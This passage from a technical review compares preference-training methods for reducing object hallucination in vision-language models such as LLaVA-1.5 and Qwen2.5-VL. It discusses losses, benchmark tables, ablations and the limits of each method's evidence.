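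OPA-DPO tries to combine outside corrections with answers that the model is likely to give. It has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images, drawn at random from the RLAIF-V data.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and with RLAIF-V's preferred answer, then corrects the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on both the corrected answers and RLAIF-V's preferred ones. It updates a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and makes two passes over the data.
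4. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. The original answer is the rejected one, and it is paired with each of the two better answers.

Supervised fine-tuning does not penalize drift from the starting model, so it can raise the probability of an answer even when DPO would barely change it. After fine-tuning, the corrected answers are no longer rare under the reference model.

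The preference loss has two more parts. One, taken from mDPO, trains the model to prefer the real image to a copy with 30% of its pixels masked. The other discourages the model from making the preferred answers less probable. Without the image term, 16% of the 7B model's descriptions on AMBER endlessly repeated a phrase or sentence. Adding it lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 15.4% to 11.6%, but coverage also fell, from 50.7% to 47.9%.

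GPT-4V also scores each sentence for accuracy, and the loss weights sentences by these scores. Yang and colleagues say this focuses training on the errors. But in the supplement to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), accurate sentences get more weight (2.5) than completely wrong ones (1). They also warn in the supplement that GPT-4V sometimes hallucinates in its corrections.

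### What the extra step adds

Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The hallucination columns give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Model and training | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
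| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| Preference training only | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

For the 7B model, adding the fine-tuning step halved AMBER hallucination with almost no change in coverage, so naming fewer objects can't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning alone raised coverage at both model sizes. Preference training then removed more hallucinations but lowered coverage below its starting level.

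The ablation supports the method more strongly than the theory. If fine-tuning helps by making the corrections learnable, preference training should reduce hallucination more after fine-tuning than without it. For the 13B model, preference training lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by 9 points after fine-tuning and by 4 points without it. For the 7B model, it lowered the rate by about 12 points either way. Because fine-tuning had already lowered the 7B model's rate, those 12 points were a larger share of what remained. This is consistent with the theory, but it could also mean that the two kinds of training help independently.

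Yang and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the 7B model, using 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Preference training alone barely changed the probability of the revised answers. The average divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after preference training alone and 0.371 after OPA-DPO, and fine-tuning accounted for most of the difference. This fits their argument, although the learning rate for fine-tuning was also 20 times higher. Preference training alone still reduced hallucination on AMBER by a third, presumably by making the faulty answers less likely.

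On AMBER, OPA-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than RLAIF-V 7B (11.6% against 16.2%) but also lower coverage (47.9% against 50.4%). Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher (45% against 38%). OPA-DPO used 4,800 samples where RLAIF-V used 16,000, but its samples included answers that RLAIF-V's judge had already selected. On the hardest POPE setting, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered yes less often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model became somewhat conservative and left out uncertain details. Its overall LLaVA-Bench score hardly changed.

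The supplement reports a larger loss of coverage for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which writes longer descriptions. Training on 2,400 samples reduced its AMBER hallucination rate from 73.3% to 25.0% and its coverage from 72.9% to 61.2%. Fine-tuning caused most of both changes, so the hallucination rate probably fell partly because the model learned to write less.

### When the model writes both answers

OPA-DPO changes the model to suit the corrections, while other methods have the model write the better answer itself. In Lim, Yun and colleagues' *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), other models check the objects, attributes and relations in an answer from LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA then rewrites the answer using the results of these checks and adds missing details. If the new version contains a hallucination, LLaVA tries again.

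Lim and colleagues compared these self-corrections with corrections by GPT-4V, using 5,200 pairs in each case. LLaVA assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability than its own original answers, but assigned the self-corrections about the same probability. Training on GPT-4V's corrections lowered hallucination on AMBER only from 32.5% to 31.7%, while training on the self-corrections lowered it to 12.6%.

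However, the two sets of corrections differ in more than who wrote them. The self-corrections had to pass repeated checks, and Lim and colleagues describe no such checks for GPT-4V's version. They also had GPT-4V enrich the descriptions, which made them less like LLaVA's own. Yang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4V for minimal edits, and their model improved by 12 points on AMBER even without the fine-tuning step.

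*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) provides a better-controlled test. Its method, ViPSy, gives the model extra visual information while it writes the training answers. LLaVA-1.5 describes an image eight times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the original and lists what they share. An object that LLaVA invented may appear in a generated picture but not in the original, so it shouldn't be on the list.

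LLaVA then writes eight new descriptions with the combined list as a cue, and the judge picks the best and worst as a preference pair. The model doesn't receive the cue during or after DPO. Nam and Jeong also had other models write the eight descriptions from the same cue, and had LLaVA write them without one. The table shows what share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions contained a hallucination after training.

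| Writer of the training answers | AMBER | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, with the cue | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, without the cue | 19.7% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with the cue | 18.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, with the cue | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with the cue | 25.6% | 29.6% |

Much stronger models produced worse training data for LLaVA than LLaVA did, which is good evidence that it matters which model writes the answers. Better information also matters, since the cue halved hallucination on AMBER. Without the cue, LLaVA's own answers were no more useful on that benchmark than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, but on Object HalBench most of the gain remained.

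Even this test doesn't show whether the benefit comes from more learnable corrections, more relevant errors or both. Changing which model writes the answers changes the rejected ones as well as the preferred ones, and the worst of eight descriptions by GPT-5 mini may contain few of the mistakes that LLaVA makes.

The SENTINEL method helps separate wording from content. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, had LLaVA-1.5 generate several versions of the next sentence in a description. Two object detectors checked whether the objects in each version were present in the image. A version whose objects were all present served as the preferred answer, paired with one that named an absent object. The researchers then added the preferred sentence to the description and repeated the process for the next sentence.

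When GPT-4 rewrote both sentences in each pair, the trained model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Exact wording therefore seems to matter little when both sentences share a style and the errors are the model's own. Peng and colleagues also tried continuing from the text that LLaVA would write by greedy decoding, errors included, instead of from a description cleared of errors. This is closer to the model's normal behaviour, but it doubled the rate from 4.3% to 8.6%, so staying as close as possible to the model is evidently not always best.

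Outside corrections can still work if the model is prepared for them. When Nam and Jeong retested the published 7B models, OPA-DPO hallucinated in 13.7% of AMBER descriptions, about the same as SENTINEL's 13.6%. Together, these experiments suggest that both on-policy data and better corrections contribute to the gain. An accurate correction helps much less if the model would hardly ever write it, and the model's own answers help more when an outside source improves them.

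Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, and ViPSy had smaller effects on newer models. AMBER hallucination fell from 24.6% to 17.3% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 26.4% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Nam and Jeong don't report coverage. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests counting, position and depth, rose from 61.9% to 64.4%, a gain that writing shorter descriptions wouldn't produce.

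### When the model never gives the right answer

Suppose a photograph shows a small clock on a shelf, and the model calls the clock a vase whenever it mentions it. Its best answer may leave the clock out, so training on its own answers can teach the model to stop saying "vase" but not to say "clock".

Self-correction has the same limit. Lim and colleagues discard an example if the 7B model fails to produce a clean answer in three attempts, or the 13B model in five. This keeps errors out of the data, but it also removes the images the model handles worst, even with help.

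In these experiments, coverage fell from 50.5% for the original 7B model to 43.7% for SENTINEL and 40.8% for the self-corrected model. Increasing the training data from 5,200 to 10,900 pairs lowered AMBER hallucination from 12.6% to 10.1%, but coverage fell to 37.8%. These losses are what one would expect if the model learned mainly to avoid risky claims, but they don't prove that missing correct answers are the cause, since preference training often lowers coverage anyway.

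The 13B model also got worse at other tasks. On MME, a broad test of perception, its total score dropped from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score for reading text in images dropped from 132.5 to 72.5. Lim and colleagues suggest that its answers became too cautious to reflect what it had learned.

OPA-DPO can add a fact that the model never produces on its own. GPT-4V can write "clock" into an answer, and fine-tuning can then make that answer likely. However, the model may learn to say "clock" without being able to recognize one. Fine-tuning RLHF-V on GPT-4V's long descriptions had roughly this effect. OPA-DPO's minimal edits probably reduce the risk, and coverage rose slightly after its fine-tuning step on LLaVA-1.5.

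Another option is to weaken the reference model's influence on words in the preferred answer that the trained model seems to predict more from language than from the image. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives these words a factor $\lambda$ greater than 1. In the formula for the ideal model, this in effect replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\lambda}$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{r/(\beta\lambda)}$, where $r$ is now the value of a single word.

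In the earlier two-answer example, setting $\lambda = 2$ for both answers would raise the correct answer's probability from 0.01% under the reference model to about 11%, instead of 1.5%. The model can then move further from its starting point, but the preferred answer still has to contain the word "clock", which a model that never recognizes the clock can't produce.

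## mDPO: making the preference depend on the image

RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO changed where the training answers come from, while mDPO changed the loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued in *MDPO* that a model trained with ordinary DPO can learn which answer reads better without using the image. They added a comparison in which only the image differs, and a series of later methods has tried to improve on mDPO.

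### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset built from the answers of 12 vision-language models. They then repeated the training without the images. DPO with images raised the model's average grade on MMHal-Bench from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. DPO without images did about as well, or slightly better, so including the images in training had no measurable benefit.

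This is weaker evidence about DPO in general, because there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. The gain was only 0.17 on 96 questions, and the hallucination rate fell only from 58% to 56%. The result might be different where DPO works well, such as with RLHF-V's corrections.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that shows how a model can learn a preference without the image. They split the model's preference for $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ into a part that comes from the question $q$ alone and a part that the image $v$ adds:

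$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid v,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid q)}}_{\text{from text alone}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid v,q)}{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid q)}}_{\text{added by the image}}$$

DPO rewards an increase in the total, regardless of which part it comes from. If the rejected answers in a dataset mention forks more often than the preferred ones, a model can lower its loss by making "fork" less likely everywhere, even for photographs that contain forks.

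### The three parts of the mDPO loss

Let $h(v,y)$ be the scaled log-ratio that DPO uses as its reward:

$$h(v,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)}$$

With $\tilde v$ for a damaged copy of the image, the mDPO loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(h(v,y^{+})-h(v,y^{-})\big)}_{\text{better answer}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(h(v,y^{+})-h(\tilde v,y^{+})\big)}_{\text{better image}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(h(v,y^{+})-\delta\big)}_{\text{anchor}}$$

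The answer term is ordinary DPO. The image term compares the score of the same good answer under the full image and under the damaged one, a random crop of less than 20% of the original. A model that ignored the image would give the answer the same score both times, so this term would stay at its starting value of 0.69. The model can lower the term by making the answer more probable with the full image or less probable with the damaged one, but only the increase directly helps a user who supplies an intact photograph.

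DPO tends to let the good answer become less probable. The anchor discourages this but does not rule it out. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0, so the anchor term is higher when the good answer is less probable than under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term is 0.60 when the good answer's log-probability is 2 nats above the reference model's and 0.74 when it is 1 nat below.

### What mDPO improved in 2024

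Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 with each loss on the same 10,000 pairs. The hallucination columns give the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench grade | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
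| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

The LLaVA result is more convincing. LLaVA's AMBER hallucination fell by 10 points while its coverage stayed slightly above the original model's, so naming fewer objects can't explain the fall. Bunny lost 8 points of coverage. Wang and colleagues call this loss minor, but the model named about a ninth fewer of the objects in the images.

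About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from 12 questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the image. Bunny's grade on these was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Its average on the other questions was also 0.4 higher with mDPO than with DPO, so the model hadn't just learned to reject every question. However, its grade on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 after.

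Adding both the image term and the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's grade by 0.68, compared with 0.22 for the image term alone and 0.08 for the anchor alone. One plausible reason is that, without the anchor, the model can satisfy the image term by making the good answer less probable with both images, as long as its probability falls faster with the damaged one. The anchor prevents this by requiring the good answer to stay probable with the full image.

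The choice of damaged image also mattered. Bunny hallucinated in 40.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions when trained with an unrelated photograph in place of the crop, compared with 27.0% for the small crops and 33.7% for crops of 20–50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unrelated photograph is too easy to recognise as wrong, so the model learns little from it.

### The normalizing term that doesn't cancel

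Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image term doesn't follow from DPO's derivation. There, the normalizing term $\beta\log Z(v,q)$ cancels because both answers go with the same image. In mDPO's image term the images differ:

$$\begin{aligned} r(v,y^{+}) - r(\tilde v,y^{+}) &= \big[h(v,y^{+}) + \beta\log Z(v,q)\big] - \big[h(\tilde v,y^{+}) + \beta\log Z(\tilde v,q)\big] \\ &= h(v,y^{+}) - h(\tilde v,y^{+}) + \underbrace{\beta\log\frac{Z(v,q)}{Z(\tilde v,q)}}_{c} \end{aligned}$$

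mDPO in effect sets $c$ to zero for every pair. The algebra is right, but the consequences are limited. Since $c$ doesn't depend on the model in training, leaving it out changes how strongly the model learns from each pair and not the direction of the update. If $c$ were 1, for example, the pair should start with a weight of 0.27, and mDPO would give it 0.50. The objection removes mDPO's theoretical justification for the image term, but the term could still work as a training signal.

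Liu and colleagues' alternative, SymMPO, uses two intact photographs. For each image $v$ it finds a similar one, $v'$, and creates a good answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. The model then has to prefer the right answer for both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(h(v,y)-h(v,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(h(v',y')-h(v',y)\big)$$

Each comparison now involves a single image, so the normalizing terms cancel. The symmetry also removes the text-only shortcut. If one photograph shows a table with forks and the other a table with chopsticks, a model that ignored the images would prefer "forks" by the same gap $g$ in both cases, and its loss would be $-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)$. This is never below 1.39, the value at the start of training, so the model can only reduce this loss by using the images. Recognising damage doesn't help either, because neither photograph is damaged.

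SymMPO adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor for each good answer and a small penalty when the two gaps differ in size. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 21,400 images with each method. They also tested the models on HallusionBench, which contains visual illusions and questions that a model may try to answer from language alone.

| Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
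|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.5% | 71.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 50.0% | 19.9% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% | 44.3% |

Both image-dependent losses did much better than DPO on AMBER's yes-or-no questions and worse on Object HalBench. The 13B model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse Object HalBench results to training captions that miss fine details, but plain DPO learned from the same captions, so this can't be the whole explanation. They don't report coverage, so DPO's model may have scored better there because it named fewer objects.

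SymMPO's gain over mDPO is small on most tests, and it isn't clear that the corrected theory produced it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, hallucination on MMHal-Bench rose from 42.7% to 50.0% without the symmetric comparison, to 54.2% without the penalty on unequal gaps, and to 59.4% without the anchor. These increases amount to 7 to 16 answers.

### Choosing a better image to compare with

A random crop may or may not contain the object that matters. In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the crop with a similar photograph from the training set. To produce the rejected answer, they blanked out words in a good answer and had the model fill the gaps when given that photograph instead of the original.

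Accuracy on the hardest POPE setting barely changed for LLaVA-1.5 7B. It was 85.10% before training, 85.03% with mDPO, 85.16% with Re-Align and 85.23% with Re-Align without the image term. Using a similar photograph as the rejected image also has a drawback, because much of the good answer may be true of it too. Xing and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well captions matched images, and the average score was 0.28 for the original photographs, 0.24 for similar ones and 0.07 for random ones.

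Feng and colleagues tested whether models detect missing content. They took 200 images, removed the key content from a copy of each, and compared LLaVA's internal representations of the originals and the copies. The two sets largely overlapped, both before and after ordinary DPO. This is consistent with a model that is insensitive to the missing content, but the evidence is indirect, because the two sets could overlap even if removing the content changed every image's representation.

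Their method, PEA-DPO, chooses the damage more carefully. It masks a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times, and keeps the copy that CLIP finds least similar to the original. It also replaces the image term with one that needs no reference model:

$$\alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\;\gamma - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,q) - \log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid\tilde v,q)}{|y^{+}|}\right)$$

The term becomes zero once the good answer's average log-probability per token is higher with the full image by a margin of $\gamma$. Feng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 4.5, which is a strange target because it requires the average token, including words like "the", to be about 90 times as probable with the full image as with one that is 91% intact. The model can hardly reach this target without failing on masked images in general.

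Feng and colleagues tested PEA-DPO only on LLaVA-1.5. For the 7B model, AMBER hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3% and coverage from 51.0% to 46.7%. They acknowledge that the model became somewhat conservative. On Object HalBench, however, PEA-DPO named 52.3% of the objects present, compared with 43.3% for OPA-DPO, and hallucinated less, so its advantage over OPA-DPO doesn't come from naming fewer objects.

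*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* adds an image that is easier to read than the original. Its method, OPPO, magnifies the region that the model attends to when it reads the question, giving a clearer view $v^{\uparrow}$, and adds noise to get a worse one, $v^{\downarrow}$. The good answer should become more probable at each step up:

$$-\log\sigma\big(h(v^{\uparrow},y^{+})-h(v,y^{+})\big) - \log\sigma\big(h(v,y^{+})-h(v^{\downarrow},y^{+})\big)$$

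The idea came from an experiment in which magnifying the attended region, without any training, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 49.3% to 58.1%. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* concludes that models often attend to the right place but don't rely on the information there. But magnification also gives the vision encoder more patches for the region, so the gain may come from better perception. One drawback of the loss is that its comparison with the magnified view can improve if the good answer becomes less probable with the original image, which is the one users supply.

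### Images that provoke the error

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build images that lack an expected object. A detector finds an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the pipeline masks it until the detector no longer finds it. The target model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the sink, the image goes into the training set. The preference pairs come from the model's own sentences, as in SENTINEL.

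The loss is ordinary DPO with the masked image as the input. Both answers are paired with the same image, so the normalizing terms cancel. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 15.0% to 2.8%.

Yang and colleagues also made a benchmark of about 800 masked images. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the missing object in 47.0% of its descriptions, but when asked directly whether the object was visible, it wrongly said yes only 3.6% of the time. The model could usually tell that the object was absent but often mentioned it anyway when describing the image. HII-DPO reduced the rate in descriptions to 17.4%. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, mDPO lowered the rate in descriptions from 68.6% to 53.2% but barely changed the answers to direct questions (52.2% to 50.7%).

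The object is always missing on this benchmark, so a model would also do well if it stopped mentioning sinks in kitchens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training could work by weakening the language prior as well as by strengthening the use of the image. Coverage would help distinguish these effects, but their AMBER results don't include it.

They also added an mDPO-style image term, using the masked images, to SENTINEL's training. AMBER hallucination on LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 14.6% to 6.7%, but accuracy on two general question sets fell by a little over a point each. Their explanation for the lower accuracy applies to every loss of this type. The image term makes the whole description less probable with the masked image, including the parts that are still true. If only the sink is masked, for example, the model is also trained against describing the stove, the window and the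 woman in the striped dress, which are all still visible. It may therefore learn to avoid detail.

### Pairs aimed at perception

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write both answers in each preference pair from different versions of the image. For one kind of pair, the model writes the good answer with an enlarged crop of the region it attends to, and the bad answer with that region partly erased. For the other kind, it writes the good answer from the clean image, using contrastive decoding to strengthen the effect of the visual input, and the bad answer from a noisy image. DPO then trains the model to prefer the good answer even when it receives the noisy image.

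An extra term, the calibration loss, resembles mDPO's image term:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v,v_{\text{crop}},q)}{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid v_{\text{erased}},q)} - C\right)$$

$C$ is the corresponding log-ratio for the bad answer under the reference model, also scaled by $\beta$. It stays fixed during training, so the loss can fall only if the good answer depends more on that region.

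The table compares the methods with published results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each figure is the share of descriptions with a hallucination.

| Method | Benchmark | Base model | Plain DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | AMBER | 21.1% | 20.5% | 20.8% |
| OPPO | AMBER | 21.1% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| P2-DPO | AMBER | 29.0% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| HII-DPO | Object HalBench | 15.0% | – | 2.8% |

The mDPO figures come from *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, which retrained mDPO on the same 8,000 examples as OPPO. On this model, mDPO's image term did not improve on plain DPO. OPPO's gain is small, but its coverage also rose, from 54.6% to 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues don't report coverage. They trained plain DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections, so P2-DPO's advantage may come as much from training on the model's own answers as from the image-dependent loss.

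### Better use of the image, or better scores

So far, the evidence that image-dependent losses improve scores is stronger than the evidence that they make models use the image more. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* tested the second claim most directly, by measuring how much training widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers. With the image, the gap grew by 0.44 after DPO and 0.50 after OPPO, but it grew slightly more without the image, by 0.53 and 0.51.

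In Feng and colleagues' formula, the image's contribution is the total preference minus the text-only part. By that measure, DPO reduced the image's contribution by 0.09 and OPPO left it almost unchanged. The subtraction is approximate because the published log-probabilities are normalized, but it suggests that OPPO mainly avoided a side effect of DPO, and that nearly everything either method taught the model about these answers was also available from text.

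OPPO's gains also depend less on the right visual evidence than its design implies. In one test, random shifts made the method magnify irrelevant parts of the training images. The share of Object HalBench descriptions in which LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated still fell from 11.3% before training to 7.5%, compared with 4.3% when the method magnified the relevant parts. Training with the wrong regions therefore produced more than half of the full gain.

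Training with mDPO lowered accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 43.5% to 27.8%, even though relying more on the image should help with this skill. DPO lowered it to 29.0% and OPPO to 31.6%. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* attributes part of the loss to the benchmark's long, complicated instructions. Results on TextVQA conflict. Yang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 7B dropped from 58.2% to 47.3% after mDPO, but Xing and colleagues measured 57.9% for mDPO, so the drop may come from a difference in how the two groups ran the test.

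A low hallucination rate on descriptions is, by itself, weak evidence of visual ability. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 75.1% of its AMBER descriptions and covered 78.0% of the objects, while their own 7B model hallucinated in 10.3% and covered 46.7%.

P2-DPO has the best evidence that training changed how a model uses the image. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, where annotators have marked the location of each answer, and divided the model's average attention inside the marked box by its average attention outside. The ratio was 14.7 before training, 15.6 after DPO on human corrections and 18.7 after P2-DPO. On questions where the ratio was above 14, accuracy was 66.3%, 65.7% and 70.1%, respectively. The higher accuracy after P2-DPO makes it more likely that the answers came from the marked regions, though attention alone doesn't prove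 this. Saying less also wouldn't be enough to answer these questions correctly, because the model has to read text in the image.

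## Preference training for models that reason before they answer

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on models that answer straight away. Many newer models first write a chain of reasoning $z$ and then the answer $y$, so the probability of the whole output splits in two:

$$p(z,y\mid v,q) = p(z\mid v,q)\;p(y\mid v,q,z)$$

When a model reasons before it answers, its answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the image. Suppose someone photographs a station clock that shows 3:50 and asks how long they have until the 4:30 train. If the model starts by writing that the clock shows 4:10, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still answer 20 minutes instead of 40.

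A long reasoning chain can also reduce the attention that a model gives to the image. Attention here means the weights that the model gives to earlier positions when it predicts the next token, which add up to 1. If LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention evenly, its 576 image positions would get 91% of the total alongside 60 text tokens, but only 54% alongside 500. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so researchers have to measure whether longer chains reduce attention to the image.

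### Errors in the chain and errors in the answer

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, looked for both effects. On 300 COCO photographs, reasoning models gave the image much less attention than Qwen2.5-VL, a model that doesn't reason first. The team then applied CHAIR separately to the chains and the answers of two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision. Most answers named an absent object when the chain had done so, but almost none did when the chain had not.

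Fang and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but it only shows that the two kinds of error occur together. A cluttered photograph makes mistakes more likely in both the chain and the answer. A causal test would edit the chain, keep the image the same and check whether the answer changed. Some errors very likely do carry over from the chain to the answer, since the chain is part of the model's input when it generates the answer.

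### Shorter chains, corrected chains and invented ones

The team's training method, C3PO, has two stages. The first shortens the model's reasoning. The model answers questions from the RLAIF-V data, and a tool, LLMLingua-2, rates how informative each token in its reasoning chain is. Descriptions of objects score high and linking words score low. C3PO deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of tokens and fine-tunes the model on the shortened chains, paired with its original answers.

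Fang and colleagues justify this with the information bottleneck, a principle by which a good chain $Z$ keeps little of the input $X$ but a lot of information about the correct answer $Y$. It should minimize

$$I(X;Z) - \lambda_{\text{IB}}\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is the information that two things share. They prove that deleting tokens never makes this quantity worse, but the proof assumes that the deleted tokens add no information about the correct answer. That is most of what one would want to know. A small word like "not" or "behind" can decide an answer.

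The second stage is preference training. Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger model, receives the image, the question, a reference answer and the chain, and corrects the chain with as few changes as possible. The corrected chain, shortened again and followed by the reference answer, is the preferred output. The fine-tuned model writes three rejected outputs for each question:

- one under normal conditions;
- one with 30% of the visual tokens masked, which makes it rely on its language prior;
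- one after a prompt that tells it to invent plausible details and ignore the image where necessary.

The invented chains are easy to produce, but they may differ from the corrected ones in style as well as accuracy, which was the problem with HA-DPO's early pairs.

The loss compares the preferred output with each rejected one. Let $h$ be the scaled log-ratio from DPO, calculated either for the chain alone or for the chain and answer together. With one weight that Fang and colleagues set to 1 left out, the loss is

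$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\sigma\big(h(z^{+})-h(z^{-}_k)\big)}_{\text{chain}}\;\underbrace{-\,\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\sigma\big(h(z^{+},y^{+})-h(z^{-}_k,y^{-}_k)\big)}_{\text{chain and answer}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(h(z^{+})\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(h(z^{+},y^{+})\big)}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The middle term is ordinary DPO on the whole output, including the chain, so the first term gives the chain extra weight. The anchor, as in mDPO, helps keep the preferred output from becoming less probable.

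Fang and colleagues trained five reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the share of captions that name an absent object.

| Model | Before training | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | Shortened chains only | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
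| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 40.3% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by more than three quarters but hardly helped these models. C3PO did better, but its gains are also small. With 300 captions per model, the sampling error on each figure is about 5 points either way, and only Orsta-R1 improved by that much. The best evidence for C3PO is that all five models improved. But Fang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each model by comparing benchmark results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

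Shorter answers don't seem to explain the gains. In a separate test on detailed descriptions, GPT-4o mini found hallucinations in 26.3% of Orsta-R1's sentences after training, down from 30.6% before. Fang and colleagues report that C3PO's descriptions were generally longer, but they don't report coverage, so the extra words may not name more objects.

On POPE's hardest setting, MM-Eureka's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it recognized about 70% of the present objects before training and 74% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.4%. The model had answered yes too rarely, and training reduced that bias but barely changed its ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

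Removing ordinary DPO on the whole output raised Orsta-R1's rate more than removing the loss term for the reasoning chain alone, which is surprising for a method built around reasoning. The rate was 35.3% with the full method, 37.3% without the chain term, and 39.7% without ordinary DPO, close to where the model started. Leaving out both kinds of induced hallucination gave 37.0%, a difference of five captions from the full method.

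### The same answer with a better or worse chain

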